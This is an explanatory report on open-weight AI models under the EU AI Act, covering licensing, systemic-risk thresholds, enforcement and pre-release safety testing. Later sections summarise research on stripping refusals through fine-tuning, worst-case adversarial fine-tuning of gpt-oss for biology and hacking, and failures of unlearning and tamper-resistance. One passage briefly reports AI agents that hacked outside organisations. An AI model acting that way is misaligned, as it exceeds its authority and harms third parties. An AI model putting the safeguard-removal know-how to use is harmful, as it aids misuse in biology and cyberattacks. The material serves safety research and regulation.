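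The free licence is therefore safer for a group that is mainly worried about the AI Act and doesn't mind companies using its model. The advantage is modest, because a good paper already contains much of what the removed duties require. If the group has any provider duties, they will include the copyright policy and the training summary, so it should prepare both whichever licence it prefers.

A group may also have good reasons unrelated to the Act for choosing a research-only licence. It may think the model is too unreliable for products, or it may have obtained the training data for research only. If it is undecided, it can start with the restrictive licence and loosen the terms later. The permissions in Apache 2.0 are irrevocable, so if the group starts with that licence and later wants stricter terms, anyone who already has a copy can keep using it under Apache 2.0.

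Making the model free for academics but charging companies is the worst choice under the AI Act. Charging companies makes the supply commercial, so the university can no longer rely on the first row of the table. It also contradicts a sole research purpose, and the Commission treats it as monetisation, so the model loses the open-source exemption too.

The company laboratory that releases the same file has a simpler decision. Its upload is commercial on either reading of the Act, so a research-only licence would normally leave it with every duty. An Apache licence would reduce its duties to the copyright policy and the summary, plus any that apply to the company's own products. The company could still sell optional services around the model.

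The rules above concern duties to a regulator. The EU's product liability law has its own test for exempting free software, and meeting the AI Act's licence conditions doesn't automatically satisfy it.

### What publishers do in practice

Few publishers on Hugging Face mention the AI Act. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched about 4.2 million repository cards, the pages that describe a model, dataset or demonstration, for the Act's name and number. The cards came from every public repository they could retrieve that dated from before 3 September 2026, a month after the Commission's power to fine model providers began. Two people then read the 2,000 cards that matched and removed the false hits, many of which came from the abbreviation "AIA", which is also a language code.

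That left 1,394 cards, or 0.033 per cent. Of these, 1,012 described models, about one in 2,000 of the roughly two million model cards. In 955 of them, the publisher made a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically in a sentence or a short paragraph. Some publishers said they complied, and others told users that compliance was up to them. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that these statements dealt more with who was responsible than with how anyone had complied.

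The low figure does not mean that 99.9 per cent of publishers are breaking the law. Most models on Hugging Face are too small or too specialised to be general-purpose, and many publishers are hobbyists or have only fine-tuned somebody else's model. A provider can also put its copyright policy on its own website, or publish a training summary without naming the Act. To measure compliance, researchers would have to identify the general-purpose models and then look for the two documents.

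Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some publishers stay silent because they are relying on the open-source exemption, and that many of them may be wrong to rely on it. They cite earlier research in which fewer than half of models had a card, so information on use would often be missing. Their suspicion is plausible, but they did not test it. Their own data are also more favourable, since 66 per cent of models now have a card, although some of those cards may be nearly empty. They also list training information as a condition for the exemption, whereas the Act requires information on architecture and use. The training summary is a duty that still applies once a model has qualified.

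Publishers can easily misread the rules. On nine cards, publishers claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply to them. One of them treated 10^23 FLOP as a limit in the Act, but it is only the Commission's indicative mark. The publisher of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 announced that it had retired both models, partly to prepare for the Act's requirements in 2026, but copies remain in circulation.

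Publishers are often careless about licensing too, even when they have chosen a suitable licence. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, traced datasets into models on Hugging Face and those models into applications on GitHub. Of the 6,664 models they collected, they checked the 4,077 that had a permissive label (MIT, Apache 2.0 or the similar BSD-3-Clause) and belonged to a chain whose dataset and application also had permissive labels.

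Only 171 of these models (4.2 per cent) came with the full text of the licence, and 132 (3.2 per cent) had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74 per cent of the applications. Large organisations did no better than the rest. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent publishers, seven were complete. The text-analysis model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 907 applications in the study depend on, has an Apache label but not the full licence text.

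Jewitt and colleagues argue that a licence label without the licence text leaves the permission unclear, and that use of the model may then fall under ordinary copyright, which forbids most copying. They may be overstating the danger, because a court could well conclude that an owner who labels a model "Apache 2.0" meant the standard text, which anyone can look up. They are software researchers and state that they are not giving legal advice. The problem is more serious for people who redistribute the model, because these licences require them to pass on a text and a notice that they never received.

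The sample is also unusual. The researchers included a model only if they could confirm that a GitHub application used it, and if its publisher, or the publisher of a model it was built on, had declared that model's training data. Only 7 per cent of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face declared any training data. The results may therefore not hold for other models, and the bias could go in either direction.

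The university can fix this in a few minutes. It should put the complete licence text and a copyright notice in the same folder as the weights, so that regulators and product builders don't have to guess what the label means.

This won't ensure that the notice stays with the model. Jewitt and colleagues also traced the few models that had complete paperwork into the applications that used them. The application kept the model's copyright notice in 121 of 2,104 links between a model and an application, or just under 6 per cent. If the products built on the university's model are similar, more than nine in ten will carry no notice naming the university, and a person harmed by one of them may have trouble finding out which model it used.

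## When an open model counts as a systemic risk

An open-source licence reduces a provider's duties under the AI Act only if the model does not carry systemic risk. If it does, the provider has all the ordinary duties, including the documentation duties that open-source providers are otherwise exempt from, plus four more. These extra duties are better suited to a company that runs its own model than to one that has released the weights.

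### Two ways into the category

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has *high-impact capabilities*, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the July 2026 amendment, still has that figure.

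The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria: the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, and the number of businesses and people using the model. A model is presumed to have a high impact because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it.

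The university's model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about one-fourteenth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. To reach the threshold with the same 15 trillion tokens, the group would have to train a model with about 111 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. On a thousand chips, that would take nearly eight months instead of 17 days.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the compute count includes the main training run and other work meant to make the model more capable before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Suppose the group had used a 100-billion-parameter model to generate one trillion of its training tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, this would add 2 × 10^23 FLOP and bring the total to 9.2 × 10^23, still less than a tenth of the threshold.

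### Whether popularity is enough

The reach criterion is hard to apply to the university's model, even though thousands of products use it. The figure of 10,000 registered users fits a company that offers its model over the internet, where each customer opens an account. The university lets people download its file without registering. Download counts are a poor substitute because they include hobbyists, users outside the EU and repeated downloads by the same firm, and they leave out copies that people pass on.

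The presumption doesn't apply to a model without registered users, but the Commission could still find from other evidence that the model has a wide reach. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists the end-users of products that contain a model among the possible sources of systemic risk. By that measure, the university's model could have a very large reach.

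The Act is unclear on whether reach alone is enough to classify a model as a systemic risk. Article 51 allows the Commission to designate a model for equivalent capabilities or impact, and recital 111 treats a significant market impact through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. However, the Act's definition of systemic risk, quoted on the Article 55 page of an online edition, covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Under that definition, reach is one of the ways such a risk can affect the market.

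Suppose the university's model tends to write code with a particular security flaw, and thousands of products inherit it. The damage could be large, but a weak model can write bad code as easily as a strong one, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities and the definition would rule out designation. A court could reconcile the two provisions by treating reach as a reason to designate models that are already close to the frontier. Allowing designation for popularity alone would leave part of the definition without effect, so it looks unlikely, although no court has decided the point. If the free upload was not a commercial supply, the model is not on the market and the Commission cannot designate it.

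### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will (the European Commission's *Article 52* page has the full procedure). A laboratory usually knows this well before training ends, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. According to *Recital 112*, early notice is especially important for planned open-source releases, because the provider may find it harder to comply after release.

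The provider can argue in its notification that the model exceptionally does not carry systemic risk, for example by showing that it used its compute inefficiently and that the model performs far worse than the leading ones. Under the European Commission's *Recital 104*, a transparent model with an open-source licence still has to comply.

The European Commission considers that the extra duties apply from the moment a model meets the threshold. If the Commission accepts the provider's argument that the model poses no systemic risk, the duties end when it informs the provider. A laboratory that publishes the weights while waiting for an answer is therefore taking a risk, because if the Commission rejects the argument, the laboratory already had all the duties on release day and can no longer delay the release.

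A provider whose model the Commission has designated as a systemic risk can request a reassessment after six months, but it must give objective, detailed and new reasons. Advances in other models might provide such reasons, because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, and a designated model can fall well behind them within a year.

### The four extra duties once the weights are public

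Article 55 requires providers to evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. They can follow the Code of Practice to show compliance, or satisfy the Commission that another method is adequate. Publishing the weights affects each duty differently.

| Duty | What the releaser can still do | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Run new tests and publish the results | Hold the model back if the results are bad |
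| Risk mitigation | Warn users, offer safety tools, publish a safer version | Filter requests to other people's copies, or repair those copies |
| Incident reporting | Report incidents that it hears about | Find misuse by searching users' requests |
| Security | Protect versions it has not published | Protect the published weights |

Evaluation is the easiest of these to continue. Signatories of the Code have to test whether safeguards withstand fine-tuning as well as cleverly worded requests, and their testers must be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model. They also have to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the one with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights provides access to the most capable version, but access to the one with the fewest safeguards may need a separate arrangement. Further tests can be necessary after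 release because people connect the model to new tools and run it with more computing power, even though the published file never changes.

Mitigation depends much more on decisions made before release. Under the Code, safeguards must be robust enough for the way the provider distributes the model, so a developer of open weights can hardly rely on refusals that others can remove with further training. The Code's examples of mitigation include cleaning the training data and keeping the weights private at first. Signatories may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for people getting round the safeguards.

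If the risks later become unacceptable, signatories must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. A releaser can stop further downloads or change the licence for future copies, but a recall won't remove copies people have already downloaded. Özcan and colleagues therefore say the Code relies on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

A signatory that suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model led to a serious incident must report it within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. An open-weight developer may never find out, because it has no record of what people do with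 their copies.

The Code suggests other ways to find out about incidents, such as monitoring public forums, software repositories, known malware, and police and media reports. Signatories must also tell modifiers and product builders where they can report incidents. But those people first have to know which model they are using, and Jewitt and colleagues found that applications rarely keep a model's copyright notice. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may reassure a releaser that expects a claim for damages.

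The security duty is meant to prevent theft and leaks, and under the Code it ends when the weights become public. Until then it matters a great deal to anyone planning a staged release, since a leak like the one reported for Stable Diffusion makes the remaining stages pointless. The Code also exempts from this duty any model that is less capable than at least one model with public weights, so more closed models become exempt as open models improve. This is sensible insofar as a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one already public, but a model that is weaker overall can still be better at one dangerous task.

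### Comparison with models already judged safe

Signatories can do less work if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. They can then skip evaluation by outsiders, the six-monthly updates to the AI Office and the published summaries of their risk assessments. To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- It raises no materially different risk scenario.
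- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- It has no known difference, for instance in its safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk to a material degree.

An open-weight developer will find it hard to use a closed model as the reference, even if the two models score the same. Samwald and colleagues list the release strategy and the ease of removing safeguards among the sources of systemic risk, so publishing the weights could be a material difference. One of the developer's own earlier open models would be a better reference. If the reference is another company's model, the developer needs enough insight into how it works. Downloading the weights may not provide that, because a full risk assessment also draws on information about training.

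The comparison is narrower than an argument about *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. There must be no reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable, so a developer can't justify a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous one that anyone can download.

One weakness of the rule is that a model on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's risk assessment. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it skipped, and by then the newer model's weights may be widely distributed.

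### Which open-weight developers have signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories of the whole Code. Several of them publish model weights, including Mistral AI, the image-model company Black Forest Labs, IBM, Google, OpenAI and Amazon. Amazon's Ergo ranked highest among American open-weight models in Raschka's comparison of December 2026. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list, though the Commission notes that new signatories may not appear immediately.

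The Code therefore has little effect on the strongest open-weight models, most of which are Chinese. Their developers still have the Article 55 duties if they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market, but they have to show the Commission that they comply without relying on the Code. They also need a representative in the EU, because the open-source exemption from that duty does not cover models with systemic risk.

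### Enforcement since August 2026

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission lists the formal powers it has had since 2 August 2026. It can issue fines, request information, obtain access to a model for testing and require risk mitigation. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The maximum fine is the same as for other general-purpose models, and the European Commission can impose a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission's *Article 101* page lists the grounds: breaking the rules, giving misleading information, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, or refusing access to the model. The Commission must first hear the provider and consider its commitments under the Code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

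The Commission began using these powers quickly, but with few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the requests from the viewpoint of a lawyer who represents such providers.

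In September, after incidents with OpenAI's agents, a spokesman for the European Commission said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls this threat new. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that in October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

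Both companies keep their leading models closed. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of the Commission designating an open-weight model, European or Chinese, or taking enforcement measures against one. Some open-weight developers may have received the August requests. The Commission may also take no action on many older open models before their August 2027 deadline.

A company that builds on a model could also start a case. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets such companies report the model's provider for breaches of Articles 53 to 55, and it covers ordinary general-purpose models too. If the university is a provider and has not published its training summary, any of the thousands of firms using its model in their own AI systems could complain.

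### Whether compute is a good measure of danger

Critics of the compute threshold argue that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Better training methods produce the same ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses more and more models that are as capable as those above it when the Act came into force. Compute also does not indicate whether the training data covered virology or how easily someone can remove the safeguards.

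Part of this criticism applies to the Act's definition rather than to compute as a measure of capability. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, but the harm a model can do does not depend on how it compares with them. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, was months behind the best closed models. A better measure of capability would confirm that gap, but the model could still produce the attacks.

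The main argument for compute is that a developer can estimate it before training and measure it before release. The developer can test the model's abilities only once the model exists, and according to recital 111, some abilities may become apparent only after people start using it. Size is also a rough guide to ability. Özcan and colleagues note that some of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, and they consider parameter count an imperfect but usable indicator. Parameter count is only one factor in compute, but the same reasoning applies to compute as a whole.

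Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models the Commission should examine first, but not which ones are safe. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the provider can rebut the presumption with some paperwork and delay. If it misses a dangerous one, the Commission has to notice the model and designate it. At that point the Commission can still demand changes to a closed model, but the weights of an open-weight model may already be on thousands of machines.

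This is a good reason to set a lower threshold for models whose developers intend to publish the weights, or to require capability tests before such releases. The Act allows either, since the Commission can change the threshold or supplement it with benchmarks, and under recital 111 thresholds may take into account how a provider will place the model on the market. The European Commission also mentions possible additional thresholds in an undated set of answers. The university's model would still fall just below a threshold of 10^24 FLOP for open weights, a tenth of the present one.

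## Testing whether safeguards survive modification

Training compute can help a regulator decide which models to examine. Testing the published weights of an open-weight model only shows how it behaves before anyone modifies it. Before the university group relies on its model's refusals, it needs to know how much effort removing them would take.

### How durable refusals are

Fine-tuning and other edits to the weights can cheaply remove refusals from open models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A defence can therefore only make removing them harder. They estimate that even an attack lasting thousands of training steps (rounds of small adjustments to the weights) may currently take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

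Casper and colleagues also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel mention hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss, the open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025. These figures count files, not misuse, and some people have harmless reasons for wanting a model that never refuses, such as writing violent fiction. The link to abuse is clearer for images. According to the survey, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

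An attacker doesn't need the skill to modify a model if someone else has already done it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models.

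Refusals can also disappear by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. A company that adapts the university's model to write medical notes could unintentionally make it less cautious, and might not notice.

Refusals are fragile because of the way developers add them. A model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which the university's model processes 15 trillion tokens. Refusal training comes afterwards and uses far less data. It changes how the model responds to a dangerous request but leaves the information needed to answer in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote earlier research that describes the usual effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. An attacker who wants help with a pathogen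 therefore only has to undo the refusal training and doesn't have to teach the model any biology.

### How to test a model before release

Developers of open models have often estimated potential harm by reporting the share of unsafe requests the model refuses. Refusal is the easiest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model. A better test starts by describing the attacker.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should write down a description of the attacker before they test anything, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. It should cover the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Otherwise, a developer can call a model safe without saying from whom, and nobody can properly compare two developers' results.

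Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker. The last column applies their scheme to the university's model.

| Attacker | What they can do | What the university can test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Use published tricks and versions that others have modified | Known ways of getting round refusals |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit the model on one machine | Short fine-tuning attacks |
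| Professional teams | Retrain all the weights and connect the model to other software | Longer attacks, with search and other tools attached |
| Well-resourced actors | Use expertise, private data and computing comparable to a developer's | Only part of what such an actor could do |

The tester then modifies the model as the attacker would and keeps the result private. The university has enough computing power to do this. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, on models slightly smaller than the university's, the full fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or 34 chip-hours. Training the university's model took 410,000 chip-hours, about 12,000 times as much.

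After modifying the model, the tester should measure what it can do, because a model that answers every dangerous question wrongly is of little use to someone planning harm. Standard tests can overstate this ability. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on a widely used four-option test of knowledge related to biological threats, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that recommends testing models after adversarial fine-tuning, warns that scores can also be too high because the training data resembled the questions. Even a high score free of these problems doesn't show that the model could guide a novice through laboratory work.

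Finally, the tester estimates the marginal risk by comparing the modified model with existing ones, which need the same modifications for the comparison to be fair. Tse and colleagues consider a simplified evaluation sufficient for releases well below the frontier, which would include the university's. This is reasonable if larger open models can already do everything the small one can. The group should check this in the areas that worry it, because a small model that specialises in one science may be better at it than its size suggests.

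### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the most detailed test of this kind when it released gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to what OpenAI's internal rules call High capability, either in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

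Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They took the role of this attacker, using OpenAI's best training methods, and made three versions of the model: one that no longer refused requests, one that specialised in biology and could search the web, and one that specialised in hacking. OpenAI did not publish any of them.

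Removing the refusals was easy, with the refusal rate for unsafe requests falling to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, whereas the biology version scored above the expert baseline of about 20 per cent. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the web browser. This fits the wrapper explanation, since much of the ability was present before the attack. The biology version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

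OpenAI compared the biology version of gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below High. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one other open model scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss.

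Specialised training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. After training on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, it scored slightly higher on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or stopping too early, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge.

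OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either area, and the company released gpt-oss. The evidence that gpt-oss added little to existing risks is fairly strong, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models and so probably exaggerated how far ahead gpt-oss was. The evidence about the worst an attacker could do is weaker, because the researchers used small training sets and simple tools, and did not try putting back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

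The hacking result also became outdated quickly. Developers try to reduce general clumsiness in each new model, and GLM-5.3's results on Firefox show how far open models had advanced by 2026. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that even small open models might eventually reach High, and that a series of releases, each adding only a little risk, could together reach that level.

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI decided by its own rules, without outside oversight, and compared its model with a baseline that keeps changing. SecureBio's involvement partly answers the objection about oversight, but OpenAI still made the decision alone. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and published no comparable tests.

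Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six reports mentioned filtering training data for safety, none mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only the one for gpt-oss included tests on adversarially modified versions of the model. Some developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

In 2026, Z.AI, whose GLM-4.5 was among the nine models without reported tests, endorsed a framework that calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step. It also had vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) discusses how the company assessed its open-weight model Inkling. The company asks whether the model is safe and whether the "ecosystem" is ready for it, including whether defenders have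 had time to prepare. OpenAI's study dealt only with whether the model is safe.

### Filtering the training data

If refusals are easy to remove because the knowledge remains in the model, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

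The filter first searched each document for terms associated with biological threats. Documents with at least two such terms went to a small classifier, a model that judged whether the text was really about a dangerous subject. This classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with enough suspicious terms, about 8 per cent of the main training set. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge. On questions about biological threats, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives.

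O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on texts about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best defences added after pretraining withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of those later defences. This resistance to harmless fine-tuning would be useful to the university, since most people who modify its model are probably building products and mean no harm.

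The filtered models failed in other ways:

- When the testers supplied a passage containing the answer, the models could use it. Someone who can find the right passage can also read it without a model, so this may not help an attacker much.
- Adding a second defence, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, largely solved that problem. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.
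- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. In other researchers' experiments, models whose developers had filtered out toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers.

It is also hard to say how much protection 10,000 steps provide. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this isn't a large amount, because an attacker who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more for very little money. They suggest that good training data may be the main obstacle, and note that the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. That cost would stop many attackers, but only until somebody compiles and shares such data.

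OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cuts. A likely reason is that half of a large dataset is still enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of filtering matter a lot, and that precise comparisons are hard because developers rarely say how much they removed. It is also unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

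The *Deep Ignorance* models are close in size to the university's 8-billion-parameter model, so the results are more relevant to the university than to a leading laboratory. If filtering took the same share of computing, it would take the group about 3,400 chip-hours. But the group is training on 27 times as much text, so at the same error rate, 27 times as many dangerous documents would get past the filter. The group also has to decide whether to filter before training starts. If it relies on refusals instead, it should assess the model's risks as if the refusals weren't there.

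### Defences added after pretraining

A group that has already trained its model can still try *unlearning*, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, or *tamper-resistant training*, which is meant to stop later fine-tuning from restoring harmful abilities. A common method of tamper-resistant training is to simulate attacks and adjust the weights until the attacks fail.

Safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning have not held up well so far. Casper and colleagues report that the best methods resist only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when outsiders test them, although their inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Part of this gap may arise because one step usually processes several examples, but outsiders also try attacks that the inventors didn't plan for. Methods that resist more fine-tuning tend to damage the model's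 general knowledge and fluency.

Unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the dangerous subject undid leading unlearning methods. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on false information about biological threats, and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. In some cases the false documents raised the models' scores on the biothreat tests, perhaps by making the models more familiar with the subject.

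These methods may still be worth using. They deter people who give up easily, and in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, combining one of them with filtering stopped some attacks that filtering alone did not. But the university shouldn't describe its model as tamper-resistant based on the inventors' own figures.

### What testing cannot yet show

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, and several of them limit what any test before release can prove. The most basic problem is that nobody knows which attacks a tester must try. Most research deals with fine-tuning, but people also merge models, remove parts of them, or compress them to run on cheaper machines, and each of these can weaken safeguards. A defence that stops one attack may fail against another, and small changes in an attack's settings can alter the result. Testing every combination would cost too much.

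A failed attack shows only that this one attack did not work. The model's worst possible behaviour is at least as bad as the worst the testers found, and they cannot say how much worse it might be. Testing with more computing power narrows the uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

Researchers also cannot reliably predict a model's abilities from its training data. A model may be able to infer something dangerous from documents that are individually harmless and that no filter would catch. No one has directly tested, in large models on realistic tasks, how far a model with a search engine but no training on a subject lags behind one trained on it. The size of that gap matters for filtering because most people who run a model as an agent will connect it to the web.

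### What a test result proves about foreseeability

If a modified copy of the university's model harms someone, a court may have to decide whether the group could have foreseen that kind of harm. Thousands of models with their refusals removed are already public, so even without testing, anyone releasing a model in late 2026 can hardly claim to have expected its refusals to last. A test adds information about what the model could do without them.

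A test that reveals a dangerous ability is strong evidence that the releaser knew about the danger. If a releaser's own modified version gave novices usable help with a pathogen, and it published the weights anyway, it could not later claim that it didn't foresee someone else modifying the model in the same way.

A reassuring test result proves much less than an alarming one. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A clean result means only that one team, with a given budget and methods, did not find a dangerous ability at the time. The group can use this to argue that it took care, but the harm may still have been foreseeable. If the group tested only what ordinary users could do, the injured person's lawyer will ask why it ignored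 professional teams.

A cautious legal department has a reason to advise against testing, since a bad result can become evidence against the group. But having no results is also risky when a realistic attack takes 34 chip-hours. In 2025, a releaser could have defended not testing by pointing out that hardly any developer reported such tests. That defence is weaker now because the EU's Code of Practice requires the tests of signatories whose models carry systemic risk, and an open-weight developer has helped write a framework that calls them necessary. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* also says that leading developers and government institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI as a credible concern. These sources mainly concern the most capable models, so they are weaker evidence of what a university should have expected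 from a model with 8 billion parameters.

Comparisons with other models are relevant to causation. If a stronger open model was already available, the group could argue that the university's release made no difference because the attacker might have caused the same harm without it. That wouldn't show that the harm was unforeseeable. If anything, known misuse of the stronger model would have made the harm easier to foresee.

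A test result also applies only to the kind of harm tested. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for biology and hacking because it feared severe harm in those areas. If the university does the same and a gang then uses a copy with its safeguards removed to write thousands of convincing scam messages, the university's finding of no serious biology risk has no bearing on whether it should have expected fraud.

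## Choosing a staged, gated or conditional release

A releaser that has tested modified copies of its model knows roughly what a stranger could do with the weights. It then has to decide who gets the model, in what form and when. It can start with limited access and publish the weights later, but once they are published it can't limit access to them again.

### From internal use to unrestricted weights

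| Option | What it prevents | What it costs science | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Any use by outsiders | Nobody else can check the results | Someone steals the weights, or another group publishes an equivalent model |
| Hosted access: outsiders send requests to the developer's machines | Unmonitored use and changes to the weights | Researchers can't examine the weights, or repeat an experiment once the developer alters the model | Users trick the model into ignoring its safeguards |
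| Gated weights: approved researchers download the file | Use by people the developer turns away | Applicants wait, and outsiders without a recognised employer may get nothing | One recipient leaks the file |
| Delayed weights: everybody gets the file later | Misuse during the delay | Replication starts late | Others build the same thing first, or nobody uses the time to prepare |
| Use-restricted licence: anyone can download the file, but some uses are forbidden | Forbidden uses by people who respect the terms | Some legitimate research becomes legally uncertain | People ignore the terms or never see them |
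| Unrestricted weights | Only what the model is unable to do even after modification | Nothing | The developer can't act on misuse it discovers later |

Developers can combine these options or move through several in turn. Thinking Machines suggests giving defenders hosted access first, so they can fix weaknesses in their systems. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model on the company's machines, vetted safety researchers could study its internal workings, and the public could use a monitored version before anyone decides whether to release the weights. Thinking Machines itself offers hosted fine-tuning. This kind of service allows much of the research that published weights allow, while the host can still watch for misuse and cut off users' access. Thinking Machines says it has not settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

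### GPT-2, released in four steps

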